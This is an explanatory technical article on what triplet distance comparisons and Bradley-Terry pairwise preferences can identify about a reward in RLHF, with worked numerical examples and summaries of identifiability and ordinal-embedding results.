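# What triplet distance comparisons reveal about a reward, compared with Bradley-Terry pairwise preferences

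## Two questions to put to a person, and what it means to identify a reward

Reward learning trains an artificial agent when nobody can write down a formula for what the agent should achieve. People compare outcomes, such as a chatbot's replies or a robot's trajectories (the whole sequences of states it passes through). An algorithm uses these comparisons to fit a reward, which is a function that gives each outcome a number. Further training then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for producing outcomes, to favour outcomes with high rewards.

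The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which developers of language models use as one stage of training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons of replies and use them to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per reply. Finally, they have the first language model answer prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this procedure in 2022.

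In the last step, the policy trains against the fitted reward without further input from people, so it matters how much of a person's real valuation the comparisons can determine. That depends on the question people are asked.

### Pairs, triplets and quadruples

Suppose a cook wants to learn what a regular customer makes of four soups. The cook could ask her three kinds of question.

- Which is better, the tomato soup or the leek soup? Her answer is a pairwise preference.
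- Is the tomato soup closer to the leek soup or to the fish soup? Her answer is a triplet comparison, and the tomato soup is its anchor, the outcome from which both distances run.
- Which two are farther apart, tomato and leek or fish and lentil? Her answer is a quadruple comparison. The two pairs need not share a soup.

Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019) point out in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* that a triplet question is a quadruple question whose pairs share an outcome. Psychologists have long used the triplet question under the name "method of triads". The customer can answer either question without revealing whether she likes any of the soups.

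The question format varies between papers. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three robot trajectories and ask which two are most alike, with no fixed anchor. Each answer gives two triplet comparisons. If tomato and leek are the most alike of three soups, and the third is fish, then tomato is closer to leek than to fish, and leek is closer to tomato than to fish. We can't tell from this answer which of the two is closer to fish. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use something close to a quadruple question. Labellers see two pairs of trajectories, say which pair is easier to tell apart, and then give a preference only within that pair.

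Much of the literature on language models uses "triplet" to mean a prompt together with a chosen and a rejected reply. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), a "preference triplet" is a prompt with two responses, and a language model labels 89,625 of them in place of a human judge. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) uses "(Prompt, Chosen, Rejected) triplets", and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses "triplet data" in the same sense. These triplets all record pairwise preferences. The prompt is the context of the comparison, and nobody measures a distance from it.

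### Four replies

We can compare the two questions using one prompt and four replies, A, B, C and D, whose true rewards are 0, 1, 3 and 7. A person who always follows the true rewards prefers D to C, C to B and B to A, and these answers determine the answers for the other three pairs.

The triplet answers depend on what the person means by distance. Here we take it to be the absolute difference in reward, so B and D are 6 apart. This is a strong assumption, but it lets us compute every answer. The other replies are then ordered by distance from each anchor as follows.

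| Anchor | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (1) | C (3) | D (7) |
| B | A (1) | C (2) | D (6) |
| C | B (2) | A (3) | D (4) |
| D | C (4) | B (6) | A (7) |

Each row holds three triplet answers. In the row for C, for example, C is closer to B than to A, closer to B than to D, and closer to A than to D. The four rows give twelve answers in all, which matches the general count of n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 triplet questions for n outcomes. A hundred replies have 4,950 pairs and 485,100 triplets.

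Three quadruple questions remain in which the two pairs share no reply, such as whether A and B are farther apart than C and D. They add nothing for these particular rewards, because the triplet answers already put all six distances in order. This is partly luck. Rewards of 0, 6, 8, 15 and of 0, 7, 9, 15 produce the same twelve triplet answers, but C and D are farther apart than A and B in the first case and closer together in the second.

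### Identification

Two candidate rewards r and r′ are indistinguishable, for a given kind of question, if they give every such question the same distribution of answers, that is, if P(a | q, r) = P(a | q, r′) for every question q and every answer a. No amount of data of this kind can then separate them, because it can reveal only the answer distribution. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* likewise treats the distribution of preferences as the basic object in comparison data, whatever process generated it, and then examines what a fitted model recovers.

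Feedback seldom determines a reward completely. It identifies the reward *up to* a set of transformations if it cannot distinguish two rewards exactly when one of those transformations turns the first into the second. Every transformation in the set must therefore leave all the answers unchanged, and no transformation outside it may do so. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives this definition.

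This problem differs from having too little data. If a person always follows the true order, rewards of 0, 1, 3, 7 and of 0, 1, 3, 4 give the same six pairwise answers, so repeating the questions can't distinguish them. But if nobody has asked about reply D yet, the next few questions may settle where it ranks. How many questions are enough is a separate, practical matter. Haghiri and colleagues estimate that about 120 of the 1,365 possible triplet answers should be enough to place 15 stimuli in a plane.

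Theorists separate the two problems by assuming there is no shortage of data. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) assumes the learner has unlimited, error-free preference labels, so any remaining failure must come from the form of the data. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) likewise defines identifiability in terms of an infinite, exhaustive set of preferences. Under that definition, identifiability is a property of the process that generates the answers, and a better learning algorithm cannot improve it.

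Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, observe that even when every triplet question about a finite set of points has been answered, the points can typically shift a little without changing any answer. For example, reply C could have a reward of 3.1 and all twelve answers would be the same. So a claim that triplets identify something needs to specify how densely the outcomes fill the space, as well as how often people answer.

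Some ambiguity is harmless because, as Skalse and colleagues note, a learned reward only has to lead to the same result as the true reward in the application at hand. The usual measure of harm is regret, the true reward lost by following the policy that is best under the learned reward instead of the one that is best under the true reward. A policy that always gives reply C when it could have given D has a regret of 4.

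### The transformations, in numbers

Triplet and quadruple answers compare distances, so the natural thing to fit to them is an embedding, which assigns each outcome a point in space so that the distance between two points represents how dissimilar the outcomes were judged to be. The soups might be points in a plane, with saltiness on one axis and thickness on the other. The customer may also have an ideal point in that plane, which she would like best, and value a soup less the farther it is from that point. An embedding can also be one-dimensional, and if distance is difference in reward, the rewards themselves are an embedding on a line.

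Four families of transformation are enough to describe what the different answers leave open.

| Transformation | Rule | 0, 1, 3, 7 can become | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | any relabelling that keeps the order | 0, 1, 3, 4 | the order |
| Positive affine | multiply by a positive number and add a constant, here 2r + 5 | 5, 7, 11, 19 | the order, and the ratios between gaps |
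| Similarity | shift, rotate, reflect or uniformly rescale, in any combination, here 5 − 2r | 5, 3, −1, −9 | the ratios between distances |
| Isometry | a similarity transformation without rescaling, here 7 − r | 7, 6, 4, 0 | the distances |

Rotation needs at least two dimensions. For example, a quarter turn about the origin takes the point (3, 0) to (0, 3). On a line, the positive affine transformations are the similarity transformations that do not reflect it. A reflection reverses all six pairwise answers in the four-reply example but leaves all twelve triplet answers unchanged.

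The monotone change from 7 to 4 preserves every pairwise answer but flips a triplet answer, because C is now closer to D than to A. Each kind of answer can therefore distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone.

### Noiseless answers and link functions

So far, we have assumed that answers are noiseless, meaning they always follow the true order, so their frequencies don't reveal the size of the reward gaps. The person prefers B to A every time and D to A every time, and these answers don't show that the second gap is seven times the first.

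Real people don't always give the same answer to the same question, and they are less consistent when two options are close. A link function is an assumed rule that turns a difference in reward or distance into the probability of an answer. Suppose A, B, C and D have rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 7. Under the logistic rule that most reward models use, a person prefers B to A (a gap of 1) about 73% of the time, C to B (a gap of 2) about 88%, and D to C (a gap of 4) about 98%. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate the gaps from these frequencies. They can then distinguish these rewards from 0, 1, 3 and 4, under which the person would prefer D to C only about 73% of the time.

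The same approach works for distances. In one model that Haghiri and colleagues describe, the observer compares two perceived differences, a random error with a bell-shaped distribution disturbs the comparison, and the sign of the result determines the answer. If the anchor is C, with A at distance 3 and D at distance 4, the observer would often choose wrongly. Errors would be much rarer with anchor A, where B is at distance 1 and D is at distance 7.

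Error-prone answers can therefore reveal more than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues show this for comparisons of trajectories, but note that the gain relies very heavily on the precise structure of the noise and on infinite data. People must answer the same comparisons often enough to yield exact probabilities, and the assumed link between reward gaps and those probabilities must be the one people follow. If the link is wrong, the reward gaps calculated from the answers will be wrong too.

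### Why ask about distance at all

There are two reasons to ask a question that cannot distinguish the best reply from the worst, even though it seems a poor way to learn a reward.

People may find triplet questions easier to answer. Ellenberg and Jain point out that if people rate how similar red and purple are on a scale of 1 to 7, one person's 2 might be another's 4. Comparisons avoid this calibration problem. They prefer triplets to comparisons between two separate pairs, arguing that people can more easily judge whether purple or green is closer to red than whether red and green are more alike than a cow and a fish. They take this claim from the scaling literature and do not test it. Haghiri and colleagues cite reports that both novices and practised observers find triplets intuitive and fast, but only in comparison with older laboratory methods, such as asking people to put a number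 on a sensation.

Neither source compares triplets with the plain question "which is better?", so the evidence that triplets are easier to answer is weaker than it looks. The user study by Bobu and colleagues comes closer, since its ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about a robot arm. A representation trained on the similarity answers predicted the relevant features of a trajectory about twice as well as a random representation did. But some participants reported trouble weighing distance from the table against distance from a laptop when they judged which trajectories were alike. Bobu and colleagues suspect that similarity questions share this weakness with preference questions, and that both get harder when several important features change at once.

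The other reason is spacing. Feng and colleagues object to ordinary pairwise comparisons partly because the answers convey only order, so a slight preference and an overwhelming one look the same. In the four-reply example, if the rewards of A, B and C are fixed at 0, 1 and 3, noiseless pairwise answers allow D any reward above 3, while the triplet answers require it to be above 6.

That tighter bound depends on one answer, that C is closer to A than to D. This answer compares distances of 3 and 4, one of the four closest comparisons among the twelve, so a real person is comparatively likely to get it wrong. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) describes the same tension in people's choices generally, where decisions near the boundary are probably the hardest to make but are needed to recover the person's preferences exactly.

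## What logistic pairwise preferences determine

Reward models for language models usually use the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise preferences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and its formalisation to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each item i has a positive strength p_i and is preferred to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item three times as strong as another is therefore preferred with probability 3/4.

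If we write each strength as the exponential of a reward, p = e^r, the formula becomes the logistic rule from the previous section:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite answer. Here they are p_i / p_j, or e^(r_i − r_j), and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(i over j) / P(j over i)] = r_i − r_j.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference in their rewards. Unlimited answers determine every preference probability, and therefore every difference in reward. The probabilities depend only on these differences, so adding 5 to every reward, for example, leaves them unchanged. Logistic preferences therefore identify the reward only up to an additive constant.

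For the four replies with rewards 0, 1, 3 and 7, the numbers are as follows.

| Preference | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.731 | 1 |
| C over B | 0.881 | 2 |
| C over A | 0.953 | 3 |
| D over C | 0.982 | 4 |
| D over B | 0.998 | 6 |
| D over A | 0.999 | 7 |

The log-odds of 1 and 2 add up to the log-odds of 3 between A and C, so the first two rows determine the third. Fang and colleagues note that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only n − 1 degrees of freedom. Statisticians usually fix the remaining constant by convention, setting one reward to 0 or making all the rewards sum to 0. The second convention turns 0, 1, 3, 7 into −2.75, −1.75, 0.25, 4.25.

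Large reward gaps are hard to measure with finite data. If a person compares D with each of the other replies 20 times, there is about a 65% chance that D wins all 60 comparisons. The best-fitting reward for D is then infinite, because raising it always improves the fit. Ford's 1957 theorem, cited by Fang and colleagues, shows that the estimates are finite if and only if, however we split the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. Developers can avoid infinite estimates by penalising large rewards, but D's estimated lead then depends partly on the penalty.

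### Comparisons have to connect the replies

We can add up log-odds only along a chain of comparisons. Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Their choices show that B's reward is 1 higher than A's and D's is 4 higher than C's. Rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 7 for A, B, C and D fit these choices, but so do rewards of 10, 11, 3 and 7, which reverse the order of A and D. Fang and colleagues therefore define identifiability relative to the comparison graph, which has a point for each item and a line between any two items that people compared. A single free constant remains only if this graph is connected.

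In RLHF the comparison graph is usually not connected, because people compare replies to the same prompt. Each prompt then has its own free constant, since adding the same amount to the rewards of all its replies changes none of the preference probabilities. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, which provides no evidence that a given poem is better than a given piece of code.

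A neural reward model computes all its scores from shared features, so it will score a poem and a program on what looks like one scale. According to *ResponseRank*, comparing scores is meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. Without such a connection, the difference between the poem's score and the program's score reflects how the network happens to generalise.

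One remedy is to ask people to compare replies to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no theoretical reason to avoid this and prove that it can improve the labels. If the rewards of replies to each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, randomly chosen replies to different prompts differ more in reward on average than replies to the same prompt, so annotators get more of the comparisons right. But the theorem assumes that people judge all replies on one scale, and it isn't obvious that they judge a poem and a sorting function that way.

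Comparison data can also be more or less connected. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* defines a connectivity score that is low when two candidate rewards can differ a lot on the test replies while hardly differing on the pairs people compared. Its experiment trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Two datasets that emphasise safety had connectivity scores of 3.3 and 0.9, and their models reached 74% and 75% accuracy. SHP had a score of 15.1, and its model reached 78% even though it separated replies by smaller reward gaps. The model trained on UltraFeedback was the most accurate, at 82%, with a connectivity score of only 9.0 but the largest reward gaps. Results from four datasets can only suggest a pattern, and the test labels came from another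 reward model rather than from people.

### The sizes come from the errors

The derivation works only if people make mistakes at the rate the link function predicts. If their answers are noiseless, every log-odds is infinite and the reward is identified only up to a monotone transformation. Rewards of 0, 6, 6.5, 7 would then fit the answers as well as 0, 1, 3, 7.

Sun and colleagues explain the logistic link by assuming that each reply has a fixed true reward, and that an annotator adds a personal bias to each reward and picks the reply with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. If the difference is Gaussian, the result is Thurstone's older model.

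The choice of link affects the inferred rewards. Applying the Gaussian link to the frequencies in the table above gives gaps of 0.62 between A and B, 1.18 between B and C, and 2.10 between C and D. Their ratios are about 1 : 1.9 : 3.4, compared with 1 : 2 : 4 under the logistic link. In principle, the answers can show which link is wrong. The Gaussian gap between A and C is 1.80, which implies that people prefer C to A 96.4% of the time, but the observed figure is 95.3%. Detecting a difference of one percentage point would take more than a thousand repetitions of the same question, and Sun and colleagues note that in reward modelling people typically compare a given pair of replies only once.

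Statisticians can also leave the link unspecified, as *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) does. It finds that multiplying all the scores and the noise by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all the scores, does not change any answer. Its method fixes one item's score and the weight of one measured feature by convention. Even then, identification depends on how widely the features and the noise vary.

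Pairwise preferences may not determine the reward's scale even when the shape of the link function is known. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) models choice probabilities as depending on utility differences and a scale parameter, often called the temperature. If β is the inverse of the temperature, the log-odds of choosing i over j are β(r_i − r_j), and the answers determine only this product. For example, rewards of 0, 1, 3, 7 with β = 1 give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 with β = 2. When β is unknown, the reward is therefore identified only up to a positive affine transformation. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* sets the temperature to 1 because rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing the temperature.

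Sun and colleagues treat β as a measure of the annotator's ability. At β = 0 the answers are random, and they become noiseless as β grows. When replies to a prompt have Gaussian rewards, the share of correct labels depends only on β times the spread of those rewards. The share is about 67% when this product is 1 and 84% when it is about 3.2. A low share could therefore come from careless annotators or from replies of similar quality.

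Using a single β for everyone is a simplification. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences were known. The fitted slope, which plays the role of β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. These were perceptual judgements, but if annotators of chatbot replies differ as much, the same difference in quality would produce log-odds six times as large for one annotator as for another.

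Because the sizes of reward gaps are fragile, Sun and colleagues avoid relying on them. They argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several replies needs only *order consistency*, meaning that it ranks replies as the true reward does, so any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward will work. This requires a weaker assumption about people, that they answer correctly at least half the time and more often when the true gap is larger. A standard classifier that predicts whether a reply will win from that reply alone can serve as the reward model. When a policy must choose between a gamble and a safe outcome, the sizes of the gaps also matter, because expected rewards depend on them.

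### Log-odds that do not add up

Suppose people preferred C to A only 88.1% of the time instead of 95.3%. The log-odds from A to B and from B to C would still be 1 and 2, but the log-odds from A to C would be 2 instead of 3. No three rewards have these differences. Xing proves that, on a connected graph, rewards that reproduce the log-odds exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, with the sign changed when we follow a comparison backwards. In this example, the loop from A through B and C back to A sums to 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. Preferences like rock-paper-scissors, where each option usually beats the next, are an extreme case of a loop that doesn't sum to zero.

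*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows that preferences always fit a Bradley-Terry model if a developer draws the chosen and rejected replies independently for each prompt. A reply's reward is then the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to appear as a chosen reply than as a rejected one. Conversely, any preferences that fit the model could have come from replies drawn this way. If a developer writes the chosen reply by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and the preferences may not fit the model.

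This also means that a perfect fit is weak evidence about anyone's values. A developer could build the dataset without anyone judging a pair, by taking all the chosen replies from a strong model and all the rejected ones from a weak model. The log-odds would still sum to zero around every loop, but the fitted reward would measure how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce a given reply.

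When no reward reproduces the preferences, training still produces one, and the same paper shows that the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another), with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fitted the model and 6.6 when they didn't. The learned reward was close to the theoretical target in both cases, so when the preferences don't fit the model, more data would bring the reward closer to that target but wouldn't remove the error in the probabilities.

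Xing shows that this target can have the wrong order. Take three replies X, Y and Z with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. People prefer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time and Y to Z 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. After 100 comparisons of each pair, X has about 120 wins and Y about 128. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by total wins when all pairs appear equally often, so it puts Y first. With the same probabilities, the fit would put X first if people compared Y with Z only a tenth as often as the other pairs. The example also violates the assumption behind order consistency, because the reward gap between X and Y equals the gap between Y and Z, yet people distinguish Y from Z much more reliably.

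Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. A fluent reply with a subtle error may look as good as a correct one to a hurried annotator, and under the Bradley-Terry model the resulting 50–50 split implies equal quality. In Xing's model, the log-odds for a pair equal a default plus an attention multiplier times the true reward gap. The default covers influences such as the order of the replies or a liking for a familiar format. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the inferred reward is the true reward rescaled. If attention varies between pairs, the log-odds for A over B and B over C generally no longer sum to the log-odds for A over C.

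If the attention multipliers are unknown, logistic preferences determine only the order of the rewards, as noiseless answers do, because any rewards in the right order fit with suitable multipliers. For example, rewards of 0, 6, 6.5, 7 fit the table of probabilities above if attention is 1/6 for A and B, 4 for B and C, and so on for the other pairs. If the defaults are unknown too, the preferences don't determine even the order, because a suitable default for each pair can make any rewards fit any answers. A bias can also pass the loop test. If people give every concise reply the same bonus, the log-odds still add up, and the bonus becomes part of the learned reward.

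Xing tested the rule on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two language models. The items were the language models, and dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of squares, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a Bradley-Terry model was true (p = 0.008). The Bradley-Terry model was therefore false for these votes but close, losing about 0.003 bits of information per comparison. The evidence against it weakened (p = 0.06) when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes pool many people and prompts, so limited attention is only one possible cause of the violation.

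Distinguishing a near-tie from a large gap that people overlook requires a measurement besides the answers. In the experiment with tilted bars, a single answer carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Annotation platforms often record response times already, but the relationship may be less clean for long written replies, which take time to read.

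### When people disagree

The answers considered so far could have come from one person, but reward datasets usually pool answers from many people, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows how pooling can mislead. Suppose 90% of people value one reply at 0.5 and a second at 1, while the other 10% value the first at 0.5 and the second at −10 because they find it offensive. The first reply has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1. But if everyone follows the logistic rule, people choose the second about 56% of the time, and a model fitted to the pooled answers gives it the higher reward. The choice rate would also be about 56% if everyone valued the second reply 0.24 above the first.

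Adding a third reply can also change the order of the first two, even if nobody's opinion of them changes. In another example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, half the people value two replies at 6 and 1, and the other half value them at 3 and 9. The pooled ranking puts the second reply first, in agreement with the averages of 4.5 and 5. Now add a third reply that everyone values at 2. It loses to the first reply 86% of the time but to the second only 63% of the time, because half the people prefer it to the second. The pooled ranking then puts the first reply at the top.

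*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous binary answers identify the overall direction of preference on each question but not finer distinctions in what disagreement means. Asking each person the same question several times helps only partly. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations with the same distribution of answers to d repeated comparisons per user but opposite rankings by average utility.

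Rankings of three or more replies contain more information than pairwise votes, because they show which preferences go together in one person. Suppose half of a population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But nobody ranks B first in the first case, while a third of people do in the second. More generally, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that binary comparisons cannot identify users' hidden preferences if each user answers finitely many questions, even with infinitely many users. They also prove that rankings of three or more replies are enough to identify these preferences, even if the rankings are incomplete. Unlike triplet comparisons, such rankings are still about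 which reply is better.

Fang and colleagues report that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not identifiable in general, but that a mixture of exactly two types is identifiable for almost all values of its parameters if people compare every pair among at least five items. This threshold is plausible because, with four items, two types and their proportions involve 7 unknowns but the pairs supply only 6 probabilities, while five items give 9 unknowns and 10 probabilities. Fang and colleagues also report that complete rankings of n items do not identify a mixture with (n + 1)/2 or more types under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. For four replies, three types are already too many. So rankings also require some restriction on the population or the replies, although they can handle more varied populations than pairs can.

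### Comparing stretches of behaviour

For a robot or a game-playing agent, people often compare short trajectory segments, and each step has its own reward. The usual model applies the logistic rule to the sum of the rewards in each segment, so the answers reveal differences between sums. If one segment earns 1 and then 3, and another earns 2 and then 2, people choose each half the time, and this comparison alone doesn't show how either total is split between the steps. Comparisons of other segments that share some of those steps may determine the split.

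The free constant can now be added to the reward for every step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that this adds the same amount to any two segments of equal length, so it cancels when they are compared. A task that gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal therefore produces the same preferences as one that gives +1 for every step, although in the second task the agent does best by never reaching the goal. When each segment is a single step, as in the standard treatment of language models, the preferences also contain no information about the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

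People may not judge segments by their total reward. The paper describes one car heading for a brick wall and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher total reward, because the scrape is penalised and the crash has not happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second. The paper proposes that people instead compare segments by regret, which here means the expected reward that a segment's actions lose relative to the best available actions. It proves that unlimited preferences based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, even when the answers contain no noise. In a grid-world delivery game, regret also predicted participants' choices better than total reward did. The proof assumes that people can recognise the best action when they see it, which becomes less likely as the task gets harder.

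## What triplet comparisons determine about an embedding

Noiseless pairwise preferences determine only the order of the rewards, however many replies people compare. Enough noiseless triplet answers can determine the relative sizes of distances, but only under assumptions about the space in which the outcomes lie. Without those assumptions, the answers determine much less.

### Distances without a geometry

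Suppose each pair of outcomes has a dissimilarity, a positive number that is the same in both directions, and these numbers have no other constraints. Noiseless quadruple answers compare every pair with every other pair, so they determine the order of the dissimilarities. They determine only the order, because any strictly increasing transformation of the dissimilarities leaves every answer unchanged. For example, if the six dissimilarities between replies A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, replacing them with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 100, in the same order, would give the same answers.

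Adding the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two outcomes is never longer than the distance through a third, doesn't help. Any numbers between 1 and 2 satisfy it, and we can rescale any list of dissimilarities into that range without changing its order.

Triplet answers contain even less information, because each one compares two pairs that share an outcome, called the anchor. Kumar and Dasgupta (2024), in *Learning Smooth Distance Functions via Queries*, call two distance functions *triplet-equivalent* if they give the same answer to every triplet question. They point out that a learner can answer every question about an anchor if and only if it knows the order of the other outcomes by distance from that anchor. Their definition allows the distance from A to B to differ from the distance from B to A, and then the order for one anchor places no constraint on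 the order for another.

If distances are symmetric, answers with different anchors can form chains. For example, if B is closer to A than to C, and C is closer to B than to D, then the A–B distance is smaller than the B–C distance, which is smaller than the C–D distance. This orders A–B and C–D, although no triplet question compares them. If no chain links two pairs, as with A–B and C–D in the earlier example of rewards 0, 6, 8 and 15, either order fits the answers.

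Without a geometry, learning the answers also takes many questions. Kumar and Dasgupta's method sorts the other outcomes by distance from each anchor, which takes at most N² log₂ N questions for N outcomes. For a hundred replies, that is about 66,000 of the 485,100 possible triplets.

### What Euclidean space adds

When outcomes are embedded in a space with few dimensions, the distances between them can't vary independently. A hundred outcomes have 4,950 pairwise distances, but in a plane, 200 coordinates determine all of them. An answer about one pair therefore also restricts the distances between many other pairs.

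Kleindessner and von Luxburg proved in 2014 that this restriction can be enough to recover the embedding's whole shape from noiseless quadruple answers. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) extended the result to triplets. The theorem concerns outcomes that are points in d-dimensional Euclidean space, with ordinary straight-line distance. It has these premises.

- The second embedding, which we compare with the true one, also lies in d-dimensional Euclidean space, so the researcher must know d.
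- The true points lie in a bounded, open region. "Open" means that every location in the region has some room around it in all d directions, so a curve drawn in a plane does not qualify.
- The region is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece.
- The points are dense in the region, meaning that there are outcomes arbitrarily close to every location. This takes infinitely many outcomes.

Under these premises, any embedding that gives the same triplet answers is a similarity transformation of the true one. The answers determine the embedding's shape, including every ratio between distances, but not its position, orientation, overall size or whether it is a mirror image. Arias-Castro shows that as a finite set of outcomes grows, every embedding that fits all the answers approaches a similarity transformation of the true one.

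Quadruple answers add nothing in this limit, because dense outcomes supply the missing chains of triplet comparisons. If people answer every triplet question about outcomes inside a ball, their answers determine the answer to every quadruple question inside a ball with the same centre and a quarter of the radius. The theorem requires only correct triplet answers within a small neighbourhood of each location, as long as the neighbourhoods overlap, so people don't have to compare distant outcomes.

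### Why only similarity transformations survive

The proof shows that the map taking each true point to its position in the second embedding must be a similarity transformation. It is easiest to follow in a plane.

1. The map sends close points to close points. Suppose it sent two very close outcomes far apart. We can choose many other outcomes in the region whose distances from one another are all larger, and chains of triplet answers force their new positions to be at least as far apart. A bounded region has no room for so many widely separated points. The map is therefore continuous, and we can extend it from the outcomes to every location in between.
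2. If x is equally far from y and z, the same is true of their new positions. To see this, move z slightly farther from x. Now x is closer to y than to z, so its new position must be at least as close to that of y. This remains true as the move shrinks to nothing. Swapping y and z gives the opposite inequality, so the two distances are equal.
3. Equilateral triangles therefore stay equilateral. Join two of them along a side to make a diamond, and the map turns it into another diamond. The centre of a diamond is the only location equally far from all the ends of the common side and also equally far from the two tips. The map therefore takes the midpoint between the tips to the midpoint between their new positions.
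4. Repeated halving extends this to quarters, eighths and, by continuity, every fraction of the way along a line segment. Straight lines therefore stay straight, and evenly spaced points on them stay evenly spaced. Such a map could still stretch one direction more than another, but that would make some isosceles triangle lopsided, which step 2 rules out.
5. The first four steps work in a small neighbourhood of each location. Where two neighbourhoods overlap, their similarity transformations must agree, and in a connected region a series of overlapping neighbourhoods links any two locations.

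On a line there are no triangles, but the midpoint of two outcomes is simply the location equally far from both.

The proof depends on exact ties, or on near-ties that tightly bound a point's position from both sides. People are most likely to get these comparisons wrong.

### Two groups with a gap between them

Ellenberg and Jain give an example on a line where the region is in two pieces. Half of the outcomes lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the other half between 0.9 and 1.1. Adding 1,000 to every position in the second group changes no triplet answer, because each outcome is still closer to everything in its own group than to anything in the other, and the outcomes in the other group keep the same order of distance from it.

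More generally, if the gap between two groups of points on a line is wider than either group, moving the groups further apart doesn't change any triplet answer. This is why the noiseless triplet answers were consistent with any reward above 6 for reply D. The other three replies, at 0, 1 and 3, form a group 3 wide, so D's reward only has to be more than 3 above the highest of them.

The groups can also change size separately without changing the triplet answers. Outcomes at 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103 give the same triplet answers as outcomes at 0, 1, 3, 100, 110 and 130. A quadruple question can distinguish the two sets, since 0 and 3 are farther apart than 100 and 101 in the first set but closer together than 100 and 110 in the second. But even quadruple answers can't show whether the groups have moved apart.

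Ellenberg and Jain illustrate the problem with a list of words, half of them colours and half animals. People will reliably say that red is closer to blue than to bird. An embedding also gives a ratio of these distances, for example that bird is ten times as far from red as blue is. Ellenberg and Jain argue that we shouldn't expect or want a method to supply this ratio, and that two separate spaces would suit the words better than one.

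Their example relies on the outcomes being on a line. In a plane, the locations equally far from bird and fish form a straight line, and asking whether red is closer to bird or to fish reveals which side of that line red is on. Different pairs of animals give lines that run out from the animal group at different angles, so enough answers can pin down red's position. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) cites a similar Euclidean result, in which comparisons with a dense set of known points locate an unknown one. When the outcomes are on a line, comparisons with the animals can't pin down red's position, because the only location equally far from two animals is their midpoint, which lies among the animals.

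So in two or more dimensions, the distance between the groups depends on questions such as whether red is more like a bird or a fish, which people have little basis for answering consistently. If they answer only questions about outcomes within the same group, then in any number of dimensions each group can move, turn and change size independently.

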